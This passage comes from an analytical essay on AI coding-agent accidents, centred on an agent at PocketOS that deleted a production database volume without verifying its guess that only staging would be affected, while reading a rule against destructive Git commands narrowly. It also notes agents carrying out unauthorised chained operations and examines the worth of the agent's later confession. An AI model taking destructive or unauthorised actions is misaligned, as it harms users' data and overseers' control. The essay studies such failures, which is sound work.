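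The rules at PocketOS give him some support. The agent's instructions, as it later quoted them, forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a Git command, so the agent arguably didn't break the rule as written. A person who understood why the rule existed would have applied it to a database too, but an agent that responds to the wording might not.

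His description fits the rest of the evidence less well. An agent that only mimicked data would have had no particular reason to search an unrelated file for a token its repair needed. The script that deleted the 48,000 files included a precaution, though the agent may have copied it. The same agent had just finished ten other repairs, and Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) rightly notes that one such accident doesn't show that agents can't work with file systems.

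The usual reply to Marcus is that people make the same mistakes. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts other people's code, meant to clear a standby database and deleted the live one. Several of the company's backup methods were then found not to be working. Nobody concluded that the engineer had been mimicking data, and an agent that makes the same mistake may also have been reasoning, but mistaken about which database was which.

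Others blame poor safeguards. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* argues that a service can reasonably assume that anyone with valid credentials means what they ask for, so protection should come from securely stored keys with narrow permissions. It compares such tools to a table saw, which is safe when people use it correctly. In the case of the 48,000 files, many Reddit users similarly blamed the developer for having no remote backup.

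Marcus thinks it is half right to blame the user, since he agrees that PocketOS should have had separate backups. But he says every experienced programmer knows to keep them, and if agents can't be relied on to know this too, they still need a skilled person to supervise them. He also thinks agents can be astonishing when a skilled person uses them, so he mainly objects to letting them work alone.

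Weak safeguards explain the size of the damage, but not why the agent chose to delete anything. A narrower token would have stopped the PocketOS agent from deleting the data, but the agent would still have tried. Abdelwahab accepts both points, describing Railway's changes and also saying that agents have no real sense of how far a command's damage could spread. Railway has an obvious interest in saying so, just as Crane has an interest in blaming his suppliers. Abdelwahab also claims that an agent which makes a mistake tends to keep going, but the agent that told Craig to stop and read doesn't fit that pattern.

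### The runs that nobody reports

None of these reports shows how often agents destroy data. To estimate that, a researcher would need

rate = runs in which an agent destroyed data / all runs in which it could have.

The rate of these accidents can't be calculated because nobody publishes how many comparable jobs agents have done. Ten disasters would be a rate of one in a thousand if agents had done 10,000 such jobs, and one in ten million if they had done 100 million. The AI Incident Database, which lists the PocketOS deletion and reprints articles such as Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), is for reports of harm, so it wouldn't include jobs that went well. The ten successful repairs out of eleven don't give a usable rate either, because the developer wouldn't have posted about them if all eleven had succeeded. AgentAbstain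 could give a failure rate because its researchers counted every run, but only for simulated offices.

The first number is also uncertain, because some companies presumably don't disclose their accidents. More importantly for the question of foresight, a careless choice often does no harm. If the volume at PocketOS had held only test data, the agent could have taken the same unchecked action and fixed the login problem, and Crane would have had nothing to report. So accidents may be a small and unrepresentative share of the cases where agents act without checking.

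These accidents also show only agents' worst performance. In 2026, agents carried out long, connected operations that nobody had authorised, so accidents alone are a poor measure of how many actions an agent can link together.

### What a confession is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, without verifying this or reading Railway's documentation. It also said it had broken every principle it was given, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* took its headline from this reply. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises readers to treat the details with caution because some of them come from the chatbot.

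The caution is justified because the agent wrote its confession after the deletion, when it could see the rules and the result, and in answer to a question that assumed it was at fault. Such a question would likely produce an apology listing the broken rules, whatever caused the deletion. Models can also be wrong about their own methods. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 in a sum that it had worked out another way.

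However, the full record of the run would allow parts of the confession to be checked. It would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume's ID, and whether Crane had asked it to delete anything. The record could confirm that the agent had guessed the deletion would stay within staging only if the agent had written this in a reasoning trace beforehand. Crane's post quotes the command and the confession, but nothing the agent wrote before it acted.

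An experimenter with the record could learn more by rerunning the decision than by asking the agent about it. They could restore the conversation to the moment before the deletion, connect the agent to a simulated copy of Railway, and run the same step fifty times. That would show whether the deletion was a fluke or the agent's usual choice. In another fifty runs, they could require the agent to first state which environment the volume served and what deleting it would remove. Its answers and next command would help show whether the original agent couldn't predict the loss, hadn't tried to, or had ignored its own prediction.
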